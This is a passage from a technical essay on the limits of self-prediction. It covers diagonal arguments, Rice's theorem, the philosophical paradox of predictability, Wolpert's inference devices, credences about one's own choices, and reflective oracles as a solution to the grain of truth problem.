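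Sifnaios describes the possibilities for any predictor at once. Consider programs that either output 1 or don't, and a judge whose job is to identify the ones that don't. For every judge there is a program that obtains the judge's verdict on its own text and responds as follows:

| Verdict on the program | What the program does | How the judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Won't output 1" | outputs 1 | wrong |
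| "Will output 1" | outputs 0 | wrong |
| No verdict | runs forever | silent |

The judge can avoid all three outcomes only if the program can't compute the judge's verdicts. A device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs could judge every ordinary program correctly, including the contrary program of any ordinary predictor. An ordinary program couldn't contradict the device, because the device would have no source code for the program to include.

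Sifnaios proves that a judge needs exactly the extra power of a device that solves the halting problem. Anyone with a correct judge that always answered could solve the halting problem by editing each program so that it outputs 1 if it halts, then asking the judge whether the edited program outputs 1. If programs can also consult the device, they can contradict the judge again, and judging them correctly takes a second device that solves the halting problem for programs with access to the first. The same construction of the contrary program works at every level.

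Sifnaios describes this as a trade-off among three desirable properties of a judge: its verdicts are definite, its verdicts are correct, and it is at the same level as the programs it judges, so that they can compute whatever it can. Any two of these are possible together, but not all three. A predictor that always outputs "left" is definite and at the same level, but often wrong. The halting device is definite and correct, but above the level of the programs. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult them, are correct in a suitable sense and at the same level, but not definite, because they answer some questions at random.

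An agent that predicts itself always meets the same-level condition, because whatever it uses to make the prediction is part of the agent. It therefore can't give a definite and correct answer to every question it could ask itself, though it can still do so for questions that don't depend on its own answer.

### Predictions with a deadline

An agent usually has to act by some deadline, so it can't deliberate forever. Lloyd considers deciders with a time limit, where giving no answer in time counts as "no". For example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight. These deciders' decisions are computable, because anyone can run the decision process up to the limit. The diagonal argument then limits how fast a general method for predicting the decisions can be.

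Suppose a predictor always answers within 1,000,000 steps. Its contrary program might spend 500 steps building its own text, up to 1,000,000 steps running the predictor, and 2 steps reversing the answer and pressing a button. It acts by step 1,000,502, and the predictor is wrong about it. So no predictor that always answers within 1,000,000 steps can be right about all programs that act within 1,000,502 steps.

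A slower predictor can be right about all of those by running each program for 1,000,502 steps and reporting what happened. If simulating one step takes ten, this takes about ten million steps, and the slower predictor's contrary program acts a little after that. Lloyd's version of the argument, which goes back to the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, lets the time limit $T$ grow with the length of the problem. No method that finishes within $T$ predicts every decision made within $T$, but one that takes about $T^2$ steps can compute the contrary decisions.

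These results again concern general methods. If a program counts to a billion and then presses left, a predictor that recognizes this form of program can still predict the press in a few steps, long before the program acts.

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, apply the time-limited argument to laboratory equipment. Their predictor is a deterministic program that receives the full description of an experiment and forecasts one bit of its result within a declared time limit. They show how to compile any such predictor into an experiment that makes its forecast wrong. In their proposed version, a single photon passes through an interferometer, which splits its path in two and recombines the parts, and then reaches one of two detectors. A controller runs the predictor on the description of this same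 experiment and adjusts one path so that the photon reaches the detector the predictor did not forecast. They stress that the failure comes from self-reference, not quantum randomness.

Their proof requires a controller that can run the predictor on the experiment's own description and use the forecast to change a setting before the same run ends. They call a design "Gödel-safe" if it prevents this. Such a design may still log the description, audit it or use it to configure later runs. They concede that the restriction reduces what the equipment can do, and compare it to the way some programming languages forbid certain constructions so that a compiler can guarantee how programs behave.

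Keeping the forecast secret wouldn't stop the controller from using it. If the controller can run arbitrary code and has the predictor's text, it can compute the forecast itself, because a deterministic predictor gives the same answer every time. The same applies to Grunberg and Modigliani's private predictions, which are private only if the agent they concern can't work them out or doesn't act on them.

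### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for any property that depends only on the function a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No program that always halts can determine from source code, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Yanofsky derives the theorem from Rogers's version of the recursion theorem. Suppose that a test for the property exists. Choose a program $a$ that has the property and a program $b$ that lacks it, and define a transformation of programs:

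$$f(x) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } x \text{ has the property} \\ a & \text{if } x \text{ lacks it.} \end{cases}$$

The test makes $f$ total and computable, so some program $e$ behaves like $f(e)$. This $e$ is a contrary program for the property. If $e$ has the property, it behaves like $b$, which lacks it. If $e$ lacks the property, it behaves like $a$, which has it. Both cases are contradictions, so the test doesn't exist.

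The theorem covers questions such as whether an agent ever presses left, whether it acts in every situation and whether it always does the same as a certain other agent. It also covers whether any prediction stays correct when the agent is given it. If we treat an agent as a program whose input is a prediction and whose output is its action, having a correct prediction is a property of the function it computes. The agent that always presses left has this property and the contrary agent lacks it, so no program can decide for every agent whether a correct prediction exists, even with just two buttons. The difficulty comes from agents that may never act. If an agent is guaranteed to act, running it once on "left" and once on "right" settles the question.

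The theorem doesn't cover many useful properties because they don't depend only on the function a program computes. Two programs can give the same outputs even if one is 50 characters long and the other 5,000, or one takes ten steps and the other a million.

### Questions a program can settle about itself

A program can compute its own length and other facts about its text, and some of these facts guarantee behavior. A program with no loops, no jumps and no calls to itself or to outside code must halt, as every program in Jones's small language TINY does. A program can build its own text, search it for these constructions and, if it finds none, conclude that it will halt. If it finds a loop, it may still halt, so the test is inconclusive. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the test doesn't decide halting for every program.

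An agent can also ensure that it will act by giving itself a deadline. Suppose it keeps a count while it deliberates and presses left if it hasn't decided when the count reaches 1,000. The limit guarantees that it will press a button, and the agent can know this from its own text without solving the halting problem. It may not know which button it will press unless it can shortcut the deliberation.

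An agent can simulate itself for 1,000 steps to find out whether it would press left, press right or still be undecided in a given situation. It can't use this method to predict the output of its current run before that run produces it.

In some restricted languages, a judge can decide whether any sentence is true. One of Sifnaios's two examples is rules written in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without general multiplication. An agent in a warehouse might press left exactly when the stock can be divided into boxes of 6 and boxes of 9, meaning that there are whole numbers $x$ and $y$ for which six copies of $x$ plus nine copies of $y$ add up to the stock. A known procedure determines the truth of every such sentence and always halts, so it correctly predicts what any agent with such a rule will do.

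The other example is a system with a fixed number of on/off cells and no outside input. A controller with 20 cells has $2^{20} = 1,048,576$ possible states, so within that many steps it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there. If it passes through 5 states and then enters a cycle of 12, a record of those 17 states is enough to predict everything it will do. An outside program can determine whether a chosen cell eventually stops changing by keeping two 21-bit counters, a copy of the 20 cells and one further bit. That takes 63 bits, more than three times the controller's memory, so the controller couldn't use this method within its own cells. Every real computer with fixed memory and no input also repeats eventually, but even one kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ possible states, too many for anyone to wait through.

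Neither language has an instruction that lets a program look up the judge's verdict on that program. Sifnaios proves that adding one brings the contrary program back, provided the language also has a program that always outputs 1 and a program that never outputs 1. No judge can then be both total and correct, however simple the rest of the language is.

Limiting lookups to the previous stage's verdicts restores an answer at every stage. At stage 0, the judge gives every program the same arbitrary verdict. At each later stage, it computes what each program would do if its lookups returned the previous stage's verdicts. Every stage is computable, and its verdicts are correct for programs whose lookups are limited in this way. For the contrary program, the verdicts alternate from one stage to the next forever, so there is no final verdict to look up.

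## Can a predictor inside a deterministic world foresee its own actions?

Philosophers of physics discuss a machine that is simpler than a contrary program. It is a box with a red light and a green light. Someone types in a prediction of which light the box will turn on, and the box turns on the other one. The box contains no predictor, yet it defeats every predictor that reports to it, whereas a contrary program defeats only the predictor whose code it contains.

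Anyone who can wire a switch could build such a box. The difficulty comes from combining it with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knows every force and position at one moment and can do any calculation, so that nothing in the future is uncertain to it. Suppose that this intellect is part of the world, works out which light the box will turn on tomorrow, and has to type its answer into the box. It seems that the intellect's answer must be right, and also that the box must make it wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

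Nothing strange would happen in the experiment itself. If the intellect types "red", the green light comes on. But the story assumes that the intellect has the right information, calculates correctly and types the result, and that the box works. These assumptions can't all be true. Philosophers disagree about which one to reject and whether its failure needs an explanation.

### From Popper to Scriven

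Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor inside the world can't foresee everything, even if the world is deterministic. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes three arguments in his paper. In two of them, a physical predictor lacks the information it needs, either because it can't describe its own act of describing or because it can't hold enough data about itself. In the other, Popper relies on Gödel to argue that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it will then have. Rummens and Cuypers object that a predictor doesn't have to consider such questions. An engineer could make it print an error message whenever it receives one, and anyone could predict the message.

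Popper's arguments about information are partly right, because a part of a world generally can't record the whole world. But the question about the box has a one-bit answer, and the intellect gets it wrong however much memory it has.

Donald MacKay argued from 1960 on that a person's choice is logically indeterminate until they make it, even if the brain is a deterministic mechanism. His argument requires that a prediction about someone count as true only if it would hold whether or not they heard or believed it. Suppose a brain scientist secretly predicts that Ann will press left, and she does. If hearing the prediction would have made her press right, then by MacKay's standard it was never true. Rummens and Cuypers find this standard implausible because what Ann does depends on what happens to her beforehand, which can include hearing a prediction.

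In Michael Scriven's 1965 version, the chooser works out the prediction herself instead of hearing it announced. She wants to defy the predictor, has the same information and can do the same calculations, so she does the opposite of what is predicted. Scriven inferred that the information implies either a false prediction or none, and that human behavior is therefore essentially unpredictable. Critics such as Lewis and Richardson (1966) argued that the outcome depends on who calculates faster. Rummens and Cuypers remove this complication by setting a deadline for the prediction that leaves the chooser time to react. Without a deadline, a fast predictor could succeed by waiting until the chooser had no time left to change course.

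They argue instead that the state of the world and its laws do imply what the chooser will do, but that Scriven confused this implication with someone inside the world deriving it. The derivation is an event that can affect the choice. Human nature isn't needed to explain the unpredictability, since a simple program can defy predictions too.

### The prediction as an event

Rummens and Cuypers put their own diagnosis into equations. Let $U_0$ be the state of a deterministic world at the start. It fixes both the prediction $P$ that the intellect types and the light $A$ that the box turns on, so there are functions $g$ and $h$ with

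$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0).$$

An observer outside the world can predict the light by setting a separate quantity $P^*$ equal to $A$. This always works because nothing else constrains $P^*$. A predictor inside the world needs its own prediction $P$ to equal $A$, but the initial state $U_0$ already fixes both. Requiring $P = A$ therefore adds a third equation for two unknowns, and the three may have no solution. Here there is none, because $A$ is always the opposite of $P$.

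The box couldn't defy the outside observer in this way. Since $P^*$ isn't an event in the world, the box could find it only by working out its own action $A$. To defy the prediction, it would then have to do the opposite of what it does, which is impossible.

The box prevents the intellect from typing the right answer, but the intellect may still know exactly what will happen. Suppose it types "red" whenever it can't find a correct answer. It can then work out in advance, like anybody else, that it will type "red" and the green light will come on. Typing "green" instead would be wrong too, because that would turn on the red light.

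Rummens and Cuypers think that when an action depends on its own prediction, a correct prediction exists only in exceptional cases, such as a box that turns on whichever light anyone types. For a box with two lights this is wrong, since three of the four possible response functions have a correct prediction. But the intellect may not type the correct prediction even when there is one. For example, an intellect that types "red" by default is wrong about a box that always turns on green.

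Most forecasts succeed because the forecaster has almost no effect on the outcome. An astronomer's computer pulls on Jupiter by gravity, but so weakly that the astronomer can leave it out of the calculation.

### Which fact could the predictor be missing?

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst accepts that the paradox arises only for predictions that are events in the world, but asks why an intellect like the one Laplace imagined can't exist in the same world as the box. Dorst groups the possible explanations by whether the intellect can't know the complete state of the world, can't compute what follows from the laws, or can't know the laws.

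Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that a predictor inside a deterministic world can't know that world's state. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events doesn't imply what happens next, however long it is, because some force missing from the list could intervene. To deduce what happens next, the predictor must also know that the list is complete, and no amount of local observation can establish that.

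The shortage of information is easier to see in special relativity. Suppose the prediction is due at noon and the box responds at 12:01. A flash of light that goes off 30 light-seconds away at 11:59:45 reaches the laboratory at 12:00:15, too late for the prediction but in time to affect the box. Ismael adds that relativity gives no objective order to the flash and noon at the laboratory, so the predictor's ignorance of the flash is more than ignorance of a past event. Anyone who had the complete state at noon would effectively have information from the future. Giving it to the box would be like having a rocket launch a probe into the past unless a sensor has already detected the probe's arrival.

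Dorst replies that the intellect doesn't need to know the state, because a lucky guess would do. In the Newtonian case, it could stop collecting data and guess that its list was complete. One can also imagine a small world made of cells, with simple laws and clearly labeled edges, where a traveler could visit every cell and piece together a past state. Appealing to the growth of small measurement errors over time doesn't help either, because engineers can build a box that tolerates small errors, such as one that turns on green whenever a lever is anywhere within a wide range.

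This objection shows that ignorance is not a full explanation. Ismael's further point still holds, that every route from the intellect's data to the light passes through the prediction itself. A guesser's prediction interferes with the light just as much as an expert's. Rummens and Cuypers give a similar diagnosis, using equations instead of causal routes.

### Laws as summaries

Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael proposed in the 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free* and later gave up. It depends on the Humean view, named after David Hume, that the laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. Opponents think that laws exist in their own right and produce or constrain events. Dorst compares Humean laws to a melody. All the notes, including those the pianist hasn't played yet, together determine which melody it is.

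Suppose the intellect has the right state, calculates correctly and types a prediction, which the box then makes false. The false prediction and the box's response are part of history, so a true summary of history can't lead from that state to that prediction. The intellect was therefore wrong about the laws, which on this view are that summary. Even a guess at the laws must fail on this view, because making the guess and typing its consequences help determine what the laws are. Dorst thinks that if the laws already existed, like writing on a stone tablet in the garden, it would be a mystery why every reader was bound to misread them.

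The solution works only if there is no fact yet about what the box will do, so it requires a theory of time in which the future doesn't exist. Dorst concedes that one such theory, presentism, appears to conflict with some of our best physics.

It may also be unnecessary. Dorst considers the idea that the intellect can't compute the outcome mainly in Richard Boyd's 1972 version, where the laws themselves are uncomputable, and sets it aside because many worlds have computable laws. But a computer inside such a world may still be unable to finish a calculation about itself in time. Wolpert's self-simulating computer, for instance, always finishes later than the moment it simulates.

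Suppose the intellect knows the true laws and the true state of the world at some early time. Together they imply everything it will do, including what it will type. If it simulates history step by step, the simulation will not have reached the present when the answer is due. If it finds a shortcut and correctly concludes that the green light will come on, it will type "red", because the green light comes on only if it types that. In both cases, the intellect cannot carry out the plan of calculating which light will come on and then typing the result, even though it knows the true laws and state.

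If the intellect calculated correctly by luck and typed the result, that would amount to a lucky guess at the light. Dorst agrees that it is obvious why such a guess fails.

The same reasoning applies to a thought experiment Dorst uses to show how strange the situation is. Avi has guessed the laws and a past state of the world. Trey, an envious colleague, plans to work out what the guess implies about a box and type the result into it. Dorst thinks Avi should become much less confident in the guess on hearing this, because if Trey calculates correctly, the guess must be wrong.

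But the calculation has to cover Trey's own typing. Suppose Trey finishes it in time and finds that the guess implies Trey will type "red" and the green light will come on. Trey then types "green", as planned, so the guess is wrong. If the guess is right, Trey won't carry out the plan successfully, so hearing about the plan is a reason to doubt Trey's chances. Avi's guess is about past events, which the plan doesn't influence.

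Garrett and Joaquin (2021) hold that the impossibility needs no explanation. Dorst answers that we should still prefer an explanation if one is available. Being told that an unstoppable force can't meet an immovable object is less useful than learning that forces have no maximum size. Gijsbers (2023) looks for the explanation in Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem. The case of Avi and Trey supports this approach, because Trey's plan is a contrary program carried out by hand. But the box only reverses one bit of input, so uncomputability isn't needed to explain why the predictor fails in that case, though it can explain why a general predictor fails.

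### "Will your answer be no?"

The philosophers' argument needs a box that receives the prediction, but Wolpert found a version that doesn't. Wolpert's 2000 paper, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, defines computers without mentioning programs, memory or speed. It defines them in terms of worldlines, which are complete possible histories of the universe.

- **Question.** A question assigns an answer to every worldline, as "Does it rain in Paris on May 3, 2030?" does.
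- **Physical computer.** A physical computer sorts the worldlines by its input and also by its output, which consists of a question and an answer.
- **Predictable.** One computer is predictable to another if, for every yes-or-no question about the first computer's answer, the second has some input that guarantees a correct reply in every worldline containing that input.

These definitions are permissive. An input counts even if it leads to the right reply by accident or already contains that reply, and the computer can be infinitely fast.

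Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* proves that no physical computer is predictable to itself. One yes-or-no question about a computer's answer is "Will your answer be no?" The computer gets this question wrong whatever input it receives. If it answers yes, its answer isn't no, so yes is wrong. If it answers no, its answer is no, so it should have said yes.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) simplifies this further by defining an inference device as two functions on worldlines. The setup function $X(u)$ gives the device's configuration in worldline $u$, and the conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$ of $\Gamma$, some setup guarantees that the device answers yes exactly when $\Gamma(u) = \gamma$.

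To infer itself, the device would have to infer its own conclusion $Y$, which has only the values 1 and −1. For the value 1, the condition is $Y = Y$, which holds under every setup, but for −1 it is $Y = -Y$, which never holds. The theorem that no device can infer itself therefore depends only on the question "Will your answer be no?" Without that question, every device would infer itself, because the only remaining question would be "Will your answer be yes?", and either answer to that is correct.

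Variants of the same question produce results that sound more alarming. Wolpert proves that for every device there is some yes-or-no quantity it can't infer, and says that in a limited sense Laplace was wrong. One example is phrased as a question about the future. Take all the states the world could be in at noon while the device displays "yes", let the laws carry them forward to midnight, and call the resulting set $H$. The device must say at noon whether the world at midnight will be outside $H$. If the laws are deterministic in both directions, the world will be outside $H$ exactly when the device doesn't display "yes" at noon, so this is the same unanswerable question.

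Two devices can't both infer each other if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. Wolpert illustrates this with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle in each square, with spins pointing up or down. The purple device chooses a row, the yellow device chooses a column, and each gives the spin of its own particle in the chosen square as its conclusion. Suppose the two spins agree everywhere in row 1 and are opposite everywhere in row 2. Then the purple device can answer "Does yellow point up?" by choosing row 1 and "Does yellow point down?" by choosing row 2, whatever column the yellow device chooses. No column lets the yellow device do the same, because every column crosses both rows. In the earlier paper, Wolpert concludes that two scientists can't both be infallible.

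These definitions don't involve time, so the theorems apply to memory and observation as much as to prediction. They also leave much inference possible. Wolpert proves that for any quantity with at least two values, some device infers it. This result is weak because a device is only a pair of functions and may be impossible to build. But a device can infer its owner's next action, as in the agent that copies the last word of its program and then presses the button with that name. There, the device's conclusion is about the button press and not about the conclusion itself.

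Some writers read the impossibility much more broadly. Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, argues from the paradox that a physical agent can't predict its own future states at all, and presents this as a necessary condition for free will. The button-pressing agent and the intellect that knows it will type "red" are both counterexamples.

### A photon that defies a forecast

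Wani and colleagues present their interferometer as a laboratory version of Wolpert's limit. Its controller sends a photon to whichever detector the predictor didn't forecast. The main difference is that the computer in Wolpert's proof fails on a question about its own answer, while the predictor here fails on a question about a detector, because the experimenters have connected the predictor's answer to the equipment. This makes the design closer to the box with two lights than to Wolpert's theorem, except that the controller computes the forecast itself.

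They also work out that the connection would require the photon to stay in flight until the controller has computed the forecast and the phase of the light has settled at its new value. If that took one microsecond, the photon would need about 200 meters of optical fiber. If the predictor's running time grows as a polynomial in the length of its code, so does the size of the whole experiment.

Wani and colleagues also claim that choosing at random doesn't help the predictor. The controller reacts to the bit the predictor actually produced, however the predictor chose it, so the forecast is always wrong. This is correct for the forecast made inside the experiment. But a second copy of the predictor outside it, tossing its own fair coin, would be right half the time, because the controller has no access to that coin.

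The paper presents the result as a worst case, with predictors expected to do well on ordinary experiments. It also considers the systems that correct errors in quantum computers during a calculation. These systems respond to measurements and don't analyze their own control programs, so they currently lack the connection that the argument requires. That connection could appear if engineers gave the systems access to their own pending instructions to save time.

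### Credences about one's own choice

A narrower dispute is whether someone who is still deciding what to do can have a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, about what she will choose. For example, can Ann have a credence of 0.9 that she will press the left of two buttons while she is still deciding between them?

Ismael starts from the reverse of Wolpert's question. If someone asks a machine "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays is correct. Similarly, a person who asks "What will I decide?" can settle the question however she likes without being wrong. Her decision gives her new information about the future, though the information is imperfect because people don't always do what they have decided. Ismael thinks expectations should allow for this.

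Ismael also disagrees with Lloyd, who attributed the feeling of freedom to the lack of a general shortcut for predicting decisions. A fast and accurate simulation of Ann's decision wouldn't remove her freedom to decide otherwise, because she could read the result and do the opposite.

On this account, decisions feed into predictions, and the two can coexist. Wolfgang Spohn (1977) and Isaac Levi took the stricter view that a deliberating agent has no credences about her present options. One of their arguments assumes that the bets a person would accept reveal her credences. Suppose pressing the right button is worth \$3 more to Ann than pressing the left one, and someone offers her a ticket that pays \$10 if she presses left. She should buy it at any price below \$7 and then press left. A top price of \$7 would normally suggest a credence of 0.7 that she will press left, but here it only reflects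 her \$3 preference for the right button. Before the offer, she may have been almost sure that she would press right.

They also argued that such credences would be useless for making the choice. Ann cares about what would follow from pressing each button, and that doesn't depend on how likely she is to press it.

Levi also held that an option Ann is certain not to take is no longer open to her. If she is certain that she will choose rationally, and she can see that the left button is worse, then she is certain that she won't press it. Only the best options would remain open, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

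Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) examined the arguments about betting and usefulness and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek (2016) defended the rationality of assigning probabilities to one's options while deliberating. A bet is a poor way to measure Ann's credence about her own action because it changes what she will do, but that doesn't show that she has no such credence. The credence can also be useful even if it doesn't help her choose a button. If the left button opens a heavy door and a colleague asks whether to stand clear, Ann needs some idea of what she will probably do before she has finished deciding. Levi's argument requires complete certainty, which people who sometimes make mistakes shouldn't have, and being certain that one won't press a button is different from being unable to press it.

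These arguments concern what bets measure, what credences are for and what makes an option available. They don't depend on diagonalization, and they apply even to an agent who has no wish to defy predictions. If Ann always did the opposite of whatever she was certain she would do, certainty about her choice would be self-defeating for the same reason that the box makes its predictions false, but Spohn and Levi didn't assume such an agent.

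Philosophical arguments about whether an agent can have credences about its own acts don't limit what a program can compute. Suppose an agent chooses between a left and a right button every morning, and partway through deliberating it writes down a probability that it will press left. If it writes 0.9 on a hundred mornings and presses left on 90 of them, its forecasts are well calibrated, whether or not philosophers call them credences. Whether they count as credences matters more in decision theory, where some accounts describe agents as revising their credences about their own acts while they deliberate.

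## Can an agent hold accurate probabilities about a world that includes it?

An agent can make well-calibrated forecasts of which button it will press each morning, but these cover only one of its habits. In an unfamiliar world, it needs a general forecasting method that becomes accurate about whatever the world contains, including the agent.

The standard method is Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a positive weight so that the weights add up to 1. Its probability for the next observation is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

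A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of a weighted list of hypotheses. If the predictor is a program, its list can't include every computable sequence. Suppose it reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and outputs the probability of each next bit as an exact fraction. Consider the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. A second program can compute this sequence by running the predictor and applying this rule. The predictor gives each actual bit a probability of at most ½, so it gives the first $n$ bits together at most $2^{-n}$. But if the sequence were on its list with weight 1/1,000, the predictor would give the first $n$ bits at least 1/1,000 for every $n$. These bounds contradict each other at the tenth bit, since $2^{-10}$ is 1/1,024. A smaller weight only delays the contradiction. So a predictor whose list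 includes every computable sequence isn't computable, and it can't be on a list of computable hypotheses.

### Responses with a jump

The predictor fails on the contrary sequence because the sequence responds to each forecast by making the predicted event either certain or impossible. If the response instead changes continuously with the forecast, as it does for the robot that conserves its battery, there is always a fixed point, which is an accurate forecast.

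Brouwer's theorem extends this result to any finite number of forecasts. For example, forecasts for three agents can be represented as a point in a cube. If the agents' responses change continuously with that point, there is at least one fixed point, where the forecasts match the responses they produce. A diagonal argument like Lawvere's requires a response with no fixed point, so it can't use a continuous one.

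Suppose an agent presses right if the forecast probability of its pressing left is ½ or more, and presses left otherwise. Its actual probability of pressing left jumps from 1 to 0 at ½, so no forecast is accurate. If we instead let the agent press left with any probability from 0 to 1 when the forecast is exactly ½, the graph of actual probability against forecast gains a vertical line joining its two pieces. This line meets the diagonal at ½, so a forecast of ½ is accurate if the agent then presses left with probability ½.

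Kakutani's theorem applies when each forecast permits a set of responses instead of a single one. It guarantees that some forecast belongs to its own set of permitted responses. Each set must be nonempty and have no gaps, and the graph of permitted responses against forecasts must be closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points.

A forecaster can't force an agent to respond this way. An agent that could read the exact forecast might always press left when the forecast probability of left is ½ or below, and press right when it is higher. Again, no forecast would be accurate. A device that gives accurate forecasts to such agents therefore has to withhold the exact number and control what happens at the threshold.

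### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle $O$ for programs that can toss a coin with any rational probability of heads. These programs can ask $O$ whether a given program $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, where $p$ is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. $M$ may also consult $O$.

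The oracle may answer at random, and each answer is independent of the others, even if the question is the same. Its behavior therefore consists of one number for each question, the probability that it answers 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every program $M$ that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, and for every $p$,

$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 1) = 1,$$
$$P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 0) = 1.$$

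Here $M^O$ is the output of $M$ run with access to $O$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

A program can use these comparisons to measure a probability. If the true value is 0.3, the program checks whether it is above ½ (no), then ¼ (yes), then ⅜ (no), and each answer halves the remaining range. Ten comparisons locate the value within 1/1,024. If the program compares the probability with 0.3 itself, the random answer moves the search to one side, but 0.3 is still at the edge of the remaining range. No finite number of comparisons can establish that the probability is exactly 0.3, so a program can't make its behavior depend on that.

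### The program that does the opposite

Let $M$ be the program that obtains its own text, asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and outputs the opposite of the answer:

$$M^O = 1 - O(M, \tfrac12).$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this question. Then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q$ is less than ½, then $1-q$ is greater than ½, so the first condition requires $q = 1$. This is a contradiction.
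- If $q$ is greater than ½, then $1-q$ is less than ½, so the second condition requires $q = 0$. This is also a contradiction.

The only remaining value, $q = ½$, is consistent because $M$ then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½ and neither condition applies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question at random, choosing either answer with probability ½.

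The coin is fair only because the threshold is ½. If $M$ queries the oracle with threshold 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives $1-q = 0.3$, so the oracle must answer yes with probability $q = 0.7$, and $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

If each guess at the contrary program's output is replaced by the program's response, the guesses alternate forever. Sifnaios observes that these guesses also average ½, but leaves open how far the match extends. It doesn't extend to other thresholds. With a threshold of 0.3, the guesses still alternate between yes and no and average ½, but the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7.

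### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by applying Kakutani's theorem to all questions at once. Imagine an infinite table of numbers between 0 and 1. For each question, it gives the probability that the oracle answers 1. For each program, including programs stopped partway through a run, it gives a supposed probability that the program will output 1. From any such table, two rules determine which new tables are permitted:

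- **Questions.** If the old number for $M$ is greater than $p$, the new number for the question $(M,p)$ must be 1. If it is less than $p$, the new number must be 0. If they are equal, the new number can be anything.
- **Programs.** The new number for a program follows from its next step. After an ordinary step, it is the old number for the program's resulting state. For a coin toss, it is the average of the old numbers for the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a question to the oracle, the weights come from the old number for that question. For a program that halts, it is the output.

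The permitted tables always form a nonempty convex set, and the closed-graph condition also holds. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions therefore gives a table that is permitted by its own rules.

The table must also be correct about programs. Induction on the number of steps $T$ shows that the number for $M$ is at least the probability that $M$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and at most the probability that $M$ doesn't output 0 within $T$ steps. If $M$ halts with probability 1, these bounds converge to the same value as $T$ grows, so the number is the true probability that $M$ outputs 1. The rule for questions then becomes the definition of a reflective oracle.

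The bounds may not meet for a program that can run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. The table may then assign any probability from 0.5 to 0.8 to the output 1. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs.

A more elementary proof works for a finite set of questions, if the programs involved ask only questions in the set and each calls the oracle at most $B$ times. For $n$ questions, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with $n(2B+1)$ players. The game's Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, give the oracle's answers. With three questions and at most two calls per program, the game has 15 players.

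Any method that finds equilibria can therefore compute the oracle's answers for such a set. But a program in the set couldn't do this calculation for its own set. Writing down the game requires working out how every program in the set responds to every possible series of answers, so the program would have to simulate itself doing the calculation, and would never finish.

### Learning about others who are learning about you

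An agent's world often includes other agents who are also making predictions. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever, each starting with beliefs about the others' strategies and acting optimally given those beliefs. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use, a condition called the grain of truth, the players learn to predict one another and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

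The condition is hard to satisfy because the real strategies are optimal responses to beliefs, and those responses may not be among the strategies that the beliefs cover. One small set of strategies does satisfy it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of them has no fixed round, so it defects only if the other player does. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, some optimal response is also in the set. If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, this no longer holds for every choice of probabilities.

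*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing responses doesn't solve the problem in general. Adding Ann's optimal strategy to Bob's list changes Bob's beliefs, which may change his optimal strategy. Adding Bob's new strategy to Ann's list may then change her optimal strategy too. The grain of truth problem is to find a large list that already contains the optimal responses to beliefs about that list.

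Leike and colleagues solved it by fixing one reflective oracle and listing every program that can consult it. They needed three results:

1. Every program on the list gives complete probabilities. No ordinary program can sort out which programs run forever, but the oracle shares out any missing probability, so nothing has to be removed from the list.
2. The weighted average of everything on the list is itself on the list. This holds, for example, for a prior that favors programs with short descriptions.
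3. Some optimal response to any hypothesis on the list is also on the list.

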